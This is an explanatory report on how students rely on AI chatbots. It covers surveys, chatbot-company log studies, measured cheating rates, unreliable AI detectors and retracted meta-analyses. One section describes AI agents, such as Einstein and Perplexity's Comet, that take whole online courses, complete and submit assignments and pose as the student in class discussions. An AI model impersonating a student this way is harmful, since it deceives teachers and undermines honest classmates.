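Strömberg and colleagues had to infer from completion times how students in China were using chatbots. Chatbot companies have the messages, and pollsters can ask students directly. Both sources cover far more people than the experiments, but they are better evidence of how often students use AI than of whether students can manage without it.

### Three meanings of dependence

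When people say that a student depends on AI, they may mean *frequent use* (she opens a chatbot for nearly every assignment), *inability* (she can't do the work without one), or *unwillingness* (she could do the work without one, or at least start it, but won't try). Only inability and unwillingness leave her worse off without AI. For example, a student who has a chatbot quiz her every evening is a frequent user and may do very well on the exam.

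Logs and surveys can detect frequent use. To detect whether students are unable to work without AI, researchers need an unaided test and a comparison with similar students who did not use AI. Unwillingness to work without it is harder to measure, since a blank answer looks the same whether the student couldn't solve the problem or didn't try. The online experiments with a skip button came closer to measuring unwillingness because they recorded when people gave up.

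### Gaming the tutor before chatbots

Students were avoiding the work in teaching software long before generative AI. A student might click through the hints until the software gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until one is right. According to Baker's *Gaming the System*, researchers first reported this in 1973, when the software ran on teletype machines. One high school student called it "sleazing." Baker wanted a more respectable term and held a contest, which produced *gaming the system*.

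In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied 70 American middle school students during a short unit on scatterplots. Observers made 563 observations, watching the students in a fixed order for 20 seconds each while pretending to look at someone else. Students were gaming the system about 3% of the time, and 24% of them did it at least once.

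Students who gamed the system more tended to score lower on the test afterward (a correlation of −0.38). Off-topic chatting took up almost four times as much class time, but its correlation with test scores was weaker (−0.19) and could be due to chance.

Students who gamed the system also knew less to begin with, so the researchers compared them with others who had started equally far behind:

| Group | Students | Test before | Test after |
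|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed the system most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similar starting scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

With only eight students in the top row, a gap as large as 44% versus 68% would appear by chance about one time in ten. The evidence is stronger across the whole group, where gaming was still linked to lower scores after the researchers accounted for starting scores and general achievement.

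The measure of gaming was crude. Observers saw gaming in about 17 of 563 observations (3%), spread across 17 students, so they probably caught most of these students only once. But random errors like this usually make a real link harder to detect rather than create a false one.

Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because the eight students spent no more time than others on off-task activities such as chatting and daydreaming. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may have gamed the steps they found hardest, where practice would have helped most, or that they cared more about finishing than about learning. Either reason could also lead a student to paste a problem into a chatbot.

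Observers can't sit in every classroom, so researchers built a detector. *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Baker, Corbett and Koedinger, describes a machine-learned model that identifies the kind of gaming associated with poor learning. The paper reports that frequent gamers learned only two thirds as much as similar students. Researchers later had to adapt the detector to new lessons because the same behavior can look quite different in the log files of two lessons, according to *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students gamed at least some of the time across several tutoring systems.

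This research is evidence that students were unwilling to try while help was available, but it does not show that they would also have refused without the software. Being watched did affect their behavior. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In classrooms, Baker's team saw students stop for the teacher and start again as soon as the teacher walked away.

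### What chatbot companies count

A detector for tutoring software can look for students avoiding work by checking for a burst of clicks on the hint button. A student can get an answer from a chatbot with one message, so a company looking for the same behavior has to judge what the student intended by that message.

In April 2025, Anthropic studied conversations between university students and its chatbot, Claude. Newsletter writer jeannebealaw's *How University Students Are (Really) Using Generative AI* reports that the company took about a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept the 574,740 that concerned academic work. The company used Clio, an AI tool that removes personal content and reports only overall patterns, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*.

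Anthropic sorted the conversations into four types. In the two "direct" types, students want a straightforward answer or a finished piece of work (Peters, 2025, *Empowering Educators*). In the two "collaborative" types, the student and chatbot work through a problem or a text together. About 47% of conversations were direct.

That figure doesn't measure the share of students who depend on Claude, or even the share of requests that replaced learning, because a student who has solved an equation and wants to check her answer may send the same message as one who hasn't tried. A collaborative conversation may also teach very little. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who kept going back to the AI to fix or check their code did worst on the quiz.

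The sample may also be unrepresentative. Downes points out in *Anthropic Education Report* that these were early adopters, and suspects that some were teachers because the collaborative conversations included tasks such as teaching the fundamentals of programming. Professors also have university email addresses, and they use Claude. Anthropic later analyzed about 74,000 conversations with people who work in higher education, and Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* (2025) reports that some were using it to grade. If 10% of the "student" conversations came from teachers and all of those were collaborative, the direct share among real students would rise from 47% to 52% (47 ÷ 90).

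For OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, an AI model classified about a million messages. Roughly 10% of them asked for tutoring or teaching. This figure doesn't measure homework outsourcing, because the study counts a request to write an essay as writing, even when a student makes it. The study also found that 49% of messages asked for information or advice and 40% asked for finished work, but those figures describe all adult users rather than students. It excludes anyone who gave an age under 18, and so nearly all schoolchildren.

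Both companies want universities and students as customers, and a finding that people use chatbots to learn helps them sell. They also choose the categories, and outsiders can't recheck the conversations. But Anthropic reported that almost half of the conversations were direct requests, which is unlikely to help it sell, so bias probably matters less than what the data leave out. A company's log ends when the student closes the chat, so it doesn't show whether she then reworks the problem by hand or submits the answer unread. The researchers in Tennessee learned more from far fewer Khanmigo messages because they could match the messages to the exercises and mistakes that prompted them.

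### What students report

Surveys can reach students no matter which chatbot they use. The research organization RAND surveyed 1,214 students aged 12 to 29 in December 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports that 62% used AI for homework, up from 48% in May. The growth came mainly from middle and high school students.

The share of students who said that AI harms critical thinking also rose, from 54% in February to 67% in December. MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* paraphrases the survey statement as being about "increased AI use for schoolwork" in general, so a student could agree with it and still think her own use was fine. In Prothero's *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (2026), Schwartz says that believing AI does harm "isn't proof that it's harming your critical thinking."

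*Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that 78% of students who didn't use AI were worried, compared with 60% of those who did. Worry may keep some students from using AI, or users may have found that it does them no harm. It may also be harming them without their noticing.

Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 39% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork feel they are missing out on learning when they use it to complete assignments, and 38% say it leads them to come up with fewer ideas of their own. But 66% say it helps them understand schoolwork and not just finish it faster.

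The title of that report overstates its evidence. The title rests mainly on the 63% of users who get answers from AI, but that figure includes students who improve an answer with what they know (35%) as well as those who hand it in unchanged (25%). Zimmermann adds in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* that 77% use AI for help without direct answers, such as brainstorming or checking their work. The two figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users must do both, and it makes little sense to divide teenagers into those who copy and those who learn. The organization's institute for AI safety, which ran the survey, gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no influence over its findings.

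One of its questions comes close to covering what students do when they lose access to AI. Forty-four percent of users had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those switched to a personal device. They clearly wanted the tool, but we can't tell from this whether they could have done the assignment without it.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and one parent of each in the fall of 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of the teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with that help. Common Sense Media's figure of 70% is higher partly because its survey asked about AI tools in general and was done half a year later, so the difference does not measure growth.

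Pew also asked how helpful chatbots had been for "completing" schoolwork. About half of all teenagers said they had been at least somewhat helpful, and 3% said they had been not very or not at all helpful. The Turkish students with GPT Base could truthfully have called it very helpful for completing their practice problems, even though they later did worse on the exam.

British undergraduates are even heavier users. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 94% of 1,054 full-time students surveyed in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common use was explaining concepts (61%), and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment. Only 8% mostly used AI and rarely turned to sources such as textbooks and lecture notes.

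In the survey, 19% of students chose "I learn more if I use AI than if I don't" as a reason to use AI, and 20% chose the opposite as a reason not to. Far more students used it to improve the quality of their work (47%) or save time (45%), the proxy goals one would expect if grades and deadlines drive its use.

Some of the 16% of students who said AI had made their experience worse described something like dependence. One wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all," and another reported being less likely now to do independent research. Stephenson and Armstrong call such comments common among these students but don't say how many there were. Kortext, which makes AI study software, sponsors the survey.

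### Where teachers and parents disagree with students

Teachers see the work students hand in but usually not how they produced it. A majority of the 545 American schoolteachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). K-12 Dive reports that 55% of teachers in the poll believe students use AI mostly as a shortcut to avoid doing more schoolwork, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% of teenage users who say it helps them understand.

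Both groups could be reporting honestly, since a student may feel she understands an explanation and still be unable to repeat it to her teacher the next day.

The gap looks smaller when the question is about critical thinking. CDT, the Center for Democracy and Technology, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 in the summer of 2025, and Education Week (2025) reports their answers on this question. The results depend heavily on whose thinking the question is about:

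| Survey | Who answered | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Week, on CDT's survey | Teachers, grades 6–12 | Worried that AI weakens critical thinking and research skills | 70% |
| K-12 Dive, on the NPR/Ipsos poll | Schoolteachers | AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking | 54% |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | Students aged 12–29 | AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking | 67% |
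| Common Sense Media | Teenagers who use AI | I feel I miss out on learning when AI completes my assignments | 39% |

Students are about as pessimistic as teachers about AI in general, but less pessimistic about how it affects them personally. The samples differ too much to prove that students see themselves as exceptions, but many people do see themselves that way when they think about risks.

Parents share the concern but often don't know what their children are doing. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did and another 28% weren't sure. In an earlier round of RAND's research in 2025, 61% of parents agreed that greater use of AI may harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of school district leaders, who help decide which products schools buy.

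### Weak students, heavy use and poor self-knowledge

Surveys of how often students use chatbots can't show how that use affects them, even if the students answer honestly. Pew found that 20% of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. If heavy users scored lower on a test, part of the gap would come from income, which affects things like whether a family can afford a human tutor.

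Some students may also turn to AI because they are already struggling, just as the students who gamed the system most had started with low scores. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, raises a related problem with RAND's data. A student with strong foundations may use AI to finish routine work faster, while a weaker one may use it to skip steps she still needs to learn, but both would report using AI for homework. Still, weakness can't fully explain the pattern everywhere, because the Chinese AI users had almost the same exam scores as other students before they started using it.

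Surveys that ask students whether they have become less capable are unreliable, because people judge their own learning badly. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool, and with or without feedback from lecturers. Those who had the AI but no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those who had both did best. The account gives no scores or sample size, but the overconfidence matches what happened in Turkey. A survey could therefore miss the problem in the least capable students, or exaggerate it if students repeat what they have heard about AI making people lazy.

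### Whether reliance grows

More students use AI each year, and some use it in riskier ways. The share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, although a different polling organization ran the first survey. These figures, like RAND's, compare totals between survey rounds. A rise from 48% to 62% could come entirely from new users who each ask a chatbot one question a month, while everyone else's habits stay the same.

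Researchers have to follow students from the time they start using AI to see whether each student's reliance grows. The Chinese records come closest to this. Homework outsourcing was more common among students who had used AI for longer, and their exam losses grew over the first months, which fits a habit that builds gradually. But students who started early may have been more inclined to take shortcuts from the beginning. In the shorter Turkish experiment, requests for answers did not rise steadily.

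## Cheating and its policing

Cheating means breaking an assignment's rules, so a student can rely on AI for every assignment without cheating, as long as her teachers allow it. Those rules differ from course to course, so the same request to a chatbot could be allowed in one class and count as misconduct in another. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) offers instructors four policies: allow AI freely, allow it only as a support tool, require it or ban it.

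Students often can't tell which uses of AI count as cheating. A student quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether it was cheating to have ChatGPT summarize a reading or help with an outline. Others said they avoid asking their teachers because admitting to any use of AI could mark them as cheaters.

Breaking the rules doesn't always reduce how much a student learns. Suppose the student in the algebra example solves all ten problems by hand, then checks them with a chatbot even though her teacher has banned AI. The chatbot finds two mistakes, and she redoes both problems. She has cheated, but she has probably learned more than she would have without the check. The Turkish students who copied from GPT Base did worse on the exam, although they broke no rule by using it, because the researchers had given it to them for practice.

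A low misconduct rate is a proxy goal. A university could end AI cheating by allowing AI everywhere, but its students might learn less as a result.

### Grades for work that nobody watches

Students have a reason to cheat when work is graded, and an easy opportunity when it is unsupervised. A committee report from MIT (2026) concludes that many of the incentives for AI cheating would disappear if the university had no grades. Students told the committee that they were most tempted to hand over their thinking to AI when they feared missing a deadline.

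An exam at Brown University shows what can happen without supervision. In March 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm, the first in his 34 years at Brown. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted to spare students still traumatized by a deadly attack on campus from having to sit in a classroom there. The exam was closed-book, but 40 students scored a perfect 100.

Serrano detected the cheating by comparing the midterms with finals that students took in person, according to This Week in Startups' *AI Agents Cheating on College Tests* (2026). This comparison is good evidence about a class but weaker evidence about any one student. A student might do worse on a final because it covers harder material or, at Brown that spring, because of the room where they took it.

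Cheating also puts pressure on students who would rather be honest. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) discusses research in which England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), and the sector body Advance HE gathered the views of more than 300 students and academic staff. Students often said that classmates used AI to finish an assessment, sometimes within minutes, and got marks similar to those of students who did their own work. Many felt at a disadvantage if they didn't use it, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Only 91 of the participants were students, so these accounts help explain the pressure but are weaker evidence of how common cheating is.

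### Three ways to count cheating

The lowest estimates come from universities' own records. For The Guardian's *Revealed*, reporters asked 155 British universities for their proven cases of misconduct, and 131 provided at least some data. Proven AI cheating rose from 1.6 cases per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 per 1,000, or almost 7,000 cases, in 2023–24. Partial figures up to May 2025 suggested a rate of about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024–25.

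Anonymous surveys give much higher figures. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford University have asked American high school students about a range of cheating behaviors, such as copying homework. Before ChatGPT, 60% to 70% typically admitted to doing at least one in the previous month, and the share was about the same in 2023. AI could have replaced other kinds of cheating without raising the total. The 2023 survey came only months after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't cover what has happened since.

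More recent surveys mostly measure AI use rather than cheating. HEPI (2026) found that 94% of British undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, but that figure includes anyone who asked a chatbot to explain a concept, which many courses allow. The share who put AI-generated text directly into their work, 12%, is a closer measure of cheating, though some of those students may have had permission.

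A third method is to submit AI-written work deliberately and see whether markers notice. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented 33 students and submitted AI-written answers for them in unsupervised online psychology exams. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and gave them grades that averaged about half a degree class higher than those of real students. The answers came from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

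| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct records | Proven cases of AI cheating in a year | About 7.5 per 1,000 students |
| Anonymous survey | High school students who admit any cheating in the past month | 60–70% |
| Covert submission | AI-written exams that markers did not flag | 94% |

The three results are compatible because they measure different things. Records include only cases that a marker suspected, reported and could prove. Surveys also include cheating that nobody noticed, although some students will lie. The Reading experiment measured how often markers miss AI work, not how often real students submit it.

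Widespread cheating could produce a tiny official rate if markers miss most of it. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 students each hand in one piece of AI-written work against the rules, and markers flag 6% of those pieces, as they did at Reading. They would flag about seven students, close to the 7.5 per 1,000 in the records. The calculation is rough and the match is partly luck, since students submit many pieces of work each year and not every suspicion leads to a finding.

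The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard each university looks for cheating, so a low count may mean that students are honest or that the university isn't checking. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* compares members of the Russell Group, a group of 24 large research universities. In 2023–24, Queen Mary University of London penalized students in all 89 of its suspected cases. Glasgow had 130 suspected cases and had so far imposed 78 penalties, while some other members reported only a handful of cases.

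The trend is just as hard to interpret. The Guardian found that as AI cases rose, proven plagiarism was falling, from 15.2 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 to an expected 8.5 the year after. Recorded cases of both kinds combined went from 20.3 per 1,000 to an expected 16, a drop of about a fifth while AI spread. A likelier explanation than a real decline in cheating is that AI cheating is harder to prove. Markus Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a generated paragraph, unlike a copied one, has no source for investigators to find.

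### From single assignments to whole courses

The tools have improved a great deal since most of these counts. In August 2026, the MIT committee of students, faculty and staff concluded that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, math and science problems, proofs and code. This is a judgment by people who teach and take these courses, and the report gives no grades for AI-written work.

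The committee also found that fewer students were coming to office hours and joining online discussions, and heard anecdotes about fewer study groups. Constantin (2026), in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, observes that none of this is a cheating problem. Students who are allowed to use a chatbot for help have less reason to ask a classmate or a teacher, and stricter enforcement won't change that.

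The New York Times reported on August 10, 2026 that some American students were having AI agents take entire online courses for them, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. AI agents operate software by themselves, clicking and typing as a person would. They take quizzes, play the course videos, write essays and pose as the student in class discussions.

Some developers build AI agents specifically for cheating. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes an Inside Higher Ed report on Einstein, an agent that a 22-year-old entrepreneur launched around the start of March to work with Canvas, a widely used platform for online courses. In November, The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) described a subscription service from a Wyoming startup that finds a student's assignments, completes them and submits them. In the company's demonstration,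 the agent finished a mock assignment in three and a half minutes and got all eight graded items right.

These reports show that agents can do such work and that some students let them, but not how many students do. The risk is greatest in asynchronous courses, where students work at any hour and may never meet the instructor. Students in online credit recovery could already earn credits by looking up answers, but they at least had to find the questions in the course, whereas an agent can complete the course without the student opening it.

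The companies mostly place the responsibility on others. The Wyoming startup told a Korean newspaper that students forget what they memorize for tests, that most repetitive assignments teach little, and that students bear the final responsibility. The second point is partly true, since plenty of homework is dull and badly designed. But the company's agent can't distinguish useless assignments from useful ones, and the company reserves the right to close accounts belonging to professors or teaching assistants.

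Perplexity has sent conflicting messages about using its AI browser, Comet, to cheat. Its chief executive publicly reprimanded someone over coursework done with Comet (Fortune, 2025). In the same month, Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) discussed a Perplexity advertisement that may have violated Australia's law against promoting cheating services. The law had little effect on *essay mills*, businesses that write essays to order, because they could close and reopen under another name, which would be harder for Perplexity, a company worth more than $20 billion.

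Perplexity also told The Verge in 2025 that students who cheat only cheat themselves. Those students do miss the learning, but their cheating also affects classmates who compete with their grades and employers who rely on them. Educators have asked for agents to identify themselves when they enter a learning platform, so that teachers can see that no student was there. Perplexity told The New York Times in response that this would put students' privacy and security at risk.

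Canvas's owner, Instructure, told The Verge that it could not control tools that run on a student's own device. Instructure has also partnered with OpenAI in a deal that gives instructors ways to build AI into assignments. Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that building AI into a course does nothing to prevent its misuse. If a teacher asks students to talk to a chatbot and reflect on the conversation, a student can have an agent do both.

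### A score in place of an author

Many universities responded to AI writing by buying detectors, and they use the detector's score as a proxy for who did the work. This proxy has the same weakness as the grades it is meant to protect. Students who can be punished for a high score have a reason to lower it, and they can do so without writing any more of the essay themselves. The MIT committee warns of an arms race between detectors and tools that disguise AI text, which would take "a lot of effort on both sides" and serve no one.

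The committee accepts that some detectors are reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI. But these detectors are unlikely to identify cases where a student used AI for an outline or to edit one section. Such uses are common and may or may not be against the rules, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't show whether a student had cheated.

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still accuse many innocent people. Washington State University's software checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work, as a university memo assumed, almost 1,500 of those flags were probably false. How much a flag means depends on how many students used AI, which the university doesn't know. In the table below, the detector checks 150,000 assignments, catches 80% of AI-written work (an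 invented figure) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| Share of assignments written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36,000 | 1,050 | 3% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 1,350 | 10% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 1,485 | 55% |

In a class where almost everyone is honest, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. Over a degree, an honest student who submits 40 assignments has about a one in three chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if each check is independent. In practice, the false flags probably fall repeatedly on the same students, whose ordinary writing resembles a machine's.

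The best-known evidence of this comes from a 2023 study, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, a figure that Goldbach and other critics still cite. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, as in the middle row of the table, a 61% error rate on the human-written ones would make 87% of the flags false.

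Later tests were more favorable to detectors. Turnitin, which sells a detector and so had an interest in the result, reported in 2023 that its false-positive rate was slightly over 1% for both native speakers and English learners on texts of at least 300 words. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors they trained on essays from the GRE admissions test, though detecting AI text is easier in essays for one exam than in essays on any subject. Still, the 61% figure is a poor guide to current software. The MIT committee continues to warn that detectors may mistake the work of non-native and neurodivergent writers for AI text.

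A false flag from an AI detector does the most harm when nobody investigates further. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector's output was the only evidence. Those students were not necessarily innocent. The figure also excludes anyone who accepted a penalty before a hearing, including honest students who saw no way to prove they had written their own essays.

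English pupils who use AI in coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level, the national qualifications that most take at 16 and 18, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

By October 2026, AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) was describing a wide move away from AI detectors among American universities. Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Yale has switched off Turnitin's AI detection, as Vanderbilt did in 2023, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector. South African universities are also becoming more cautious. Mashabane asked nine of them for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) and found that some had dropped their detectors and many stressed that a score is not conclusive evidence. Josh Fleming, the OfS's director of strategy, considers the software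 too unreliable for disciplinary use, and MIT's discipline committee does not accept a detector's output as sufficient by itself.

Universities still accuse students of cheating without using detectors. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the procedures of all 140 British universities, describes a growing reliance on declarations, oral examinations and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. An oral examination at least lets a student show that she understands her essay, but she may explain her own work badly if she is nervous. A frightened student may also falsely admit to cheating to end the process.

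### What it costs to change the assessment

Fleming would prefer assessments that make cheating impossible, according to the Chinese summary. The OfS now expects universities to use "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Universities that fail to prevent misuse could face fines. Many are far from meeting this expectation. Phil Newton of Swansea University used freedom of information requests in 2024 to find out how British universities ran their exams. He found that 78% set remote exams but only 10% supervised them online, according to 雷科技's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026).

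The case for supervised exams is strong, because nearly all the better evidence about AI and learning comes from unaided tests, and a university that never gives one can't know what its students have learned. But students can cheat in supervised exams too. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who called a case in New Zealand involving smart glasses "the tip of the iceberg."

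An hour-long exam also can't show whether a student can think about a hard problem for a week. The MIT committee argues that if exams count for much more of the grade, students will have less reason to put effort into long problem sets and projects, from which they learn the most. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which rewarding a measured task, here the exam, draws effort away from other tasks. The committee based its concerns on its members' experience and on what instructors and students told it, so the size of the loss is unknown.

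Oral exams test understanding more directly, but they take a lot of staff time. Giving 200 students a 20-minute exam each would take one examiner about 67 hours. The committee recommends oral exams, portfolios, and take-home assignments that students then discuss in class. It expects these changes to require more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes.

Teachers can also watch the work as it develops. According to Fortune (2025), Kelly Gibson, who teaches high school in rural Oregon, used to give students two weeks to write an essay but now has them write in class and talk through their reading. *These teachers fight AI cheating* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the director of the writing program at the University of Baltimore recommended an app that tracks students' activity as they write. An honest student can show this record to a teacher who accuses her of cheating. But the record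 is another form of indirect evidence of authorship, and collecting it puts every student under surveillance to catch those who cheat.

A further step is to stop grading homework, which a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has called for, according to *'Online exams are now a waste of time'* (Cawley, 2026). Students would then gain no marks by copying, and those who want to pass the exam would have a reason to practice. But a student with four graded courses and one ungraded problem set might skip the problem set. A small weight, like the 10% in the invented grade example, might be a compromise.

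The committee rejected a limit on the number of A's, a popular answer to grade inflation, because it would increase the temptation to take shortcuts with AI. It also wants courses to explain why they restrict AI, because it thinks students are more likely to follow a rule if they understand what they would lose by breaking it. That is plausible, but students will still face pressure from deadlines and classmates.

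The University of Bath bans AI in some exams and openly assumes that students will use it in other assessments. The university therefore doesn't need to investigate AI use in those assessments, and it can easily enforce the ban in the exams. This approach works best on a campus, where the university can hold exams in person.

Many students can't take exams in person. Mills points to people with jobs, families or disabilities for whom online study is the only option, and 57% of courses at California's community colleges were online in 2023. A parent who works nights might have to give up the degree if the university required every exam in person. Universities could supervise online students' exams by webcam, but the MIT committee found that current software for locking down students' computers is buggy and feels like surveillance. The European Union treats systems that monitor students during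 tests as high-risk, which brings extra legal obligations.

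## What reviews of the research conclude

Dozens of reviews each combine studies of AI in education into one average effect, and some include scores from tests that students took with a chatbot's help. These averages are often very large, and people have widely shared them as evidence that AI improves learning.

### How a meta-analysis can mislead

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers search for studies of a similar question, convert each result into standard deviations (SD) and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

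Suppose a trial with 1,600 students finds a gain of 0.10 SD and another with 64 students finds a gain of 0.80 SD. The simple average is 0.45 SD. But the small trial's estimate is five times as uncertain, so if both trials measured the same effect, the large one should get 25 times the weight. The weighted average is then about 0.13 SD.

But an essay helper and a math tutor probably don't have the same effect, so researchers usually also allow for real differences between studies. The larger those differences are, the less a study's size affects its weight in the average. If true effects vary around their average by about 0.5 SD, the two trials count almost equally and the average rises to 0.41. A few small studies with very large effects can therefore raise the average a lot.

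An average also means little if the studies measured different things. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies, with 1,069 participants, that compared students who learned programming with and without AI:

| Could the AI group use AI in the exam? | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
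|---|---|---|---|
| No | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Yes | 3 | +0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| All studies | 10 | +0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The top row measures learning and the second measures performance with AI help. The overall average mixes the two, so it measures neither. Maier and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the tool, the programming language, the students' level of education, the length of the study or random assignment. Only access to AI in the exam clearly made a difference.

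### A retracted meta-analysis

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 ChatGPT studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They reported that ChatGPT raised "learning performance" by 0.867 SD, enough to move a student in the middle of the class ahead of about 81% of it. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and the educational technology industry used it to promote classroom AI products.

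Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway examined Wang and Fan's paper in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* and asked the journal to retract it. They found discrepancies in the number of studies and said Wang and Fan had not weighted the results properly. The chart in Wang and Fan's paper implied an average closer to 0.5 SD than to 0.867. Wang and Fan had also mislabeled several studies, included one that had already been retracted, and relied on others that were very small or reported implausibly large effects.

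The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publishing it. According to its retraction notice, the discrepancies "undermine the Editor's confidence in the validity of the analysis." Springer Nature said Wang and Fan never responded when it contacted them.

An average of 0.5 SD would still be large, but correcting the calculation would not improve the underlying studies. Meta-analyses with very large effects also keep appearing. *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems* (Pedro, 2026) discusses one from the summer after the retraction. A conference paper from April 2026, *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates’ Learning Outcomes*, reports an average gain of 2.331 SD in language skills. That would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of 99% of it, which is hard to believe of any teaching method.

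### What a fair comparison needs

Another influential meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues (2025), combined 62 studies and found that ChatGPT improved academic performance by 0.70 SD. Weidlich and colleagues replied in a commentary that a study must meet at least three conditions before anyone can credit ChatGPT with improving learning:

1. It describes precisely what the students did with ChatGPT.
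2. It compares them with a meaningful control group.
3. It uses a test that is a valid measure of learning.

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) then checked whether the studies behind both meta-analyses gave the groups with and without ChatGPT the same teaching methods, study time and amount of practice with the kind of task on the test. Many did not, and many papers left out the details needed to tell. The most common finding was that the ChatGPT group learned more, but these comparisons often had both problems. ChatGPT may have helped in some of those studies, but the students may also have gained from extra practice or better teaching.

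Deng and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in the studies they used, including simplistic measures of learning. They also called their outcome "academic performance," which could include work done with ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues don't accept this as a defense, because the question in the paper's title is whether ChatGPT enhances *learning*.

### Thirty-nine positive findings

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana. All 39 meta-analyses reported substantial benefits from AI in education. O'Neill audited 14 of them, which together had more than 3,000 citations, and examined a sample of the studies they combined.

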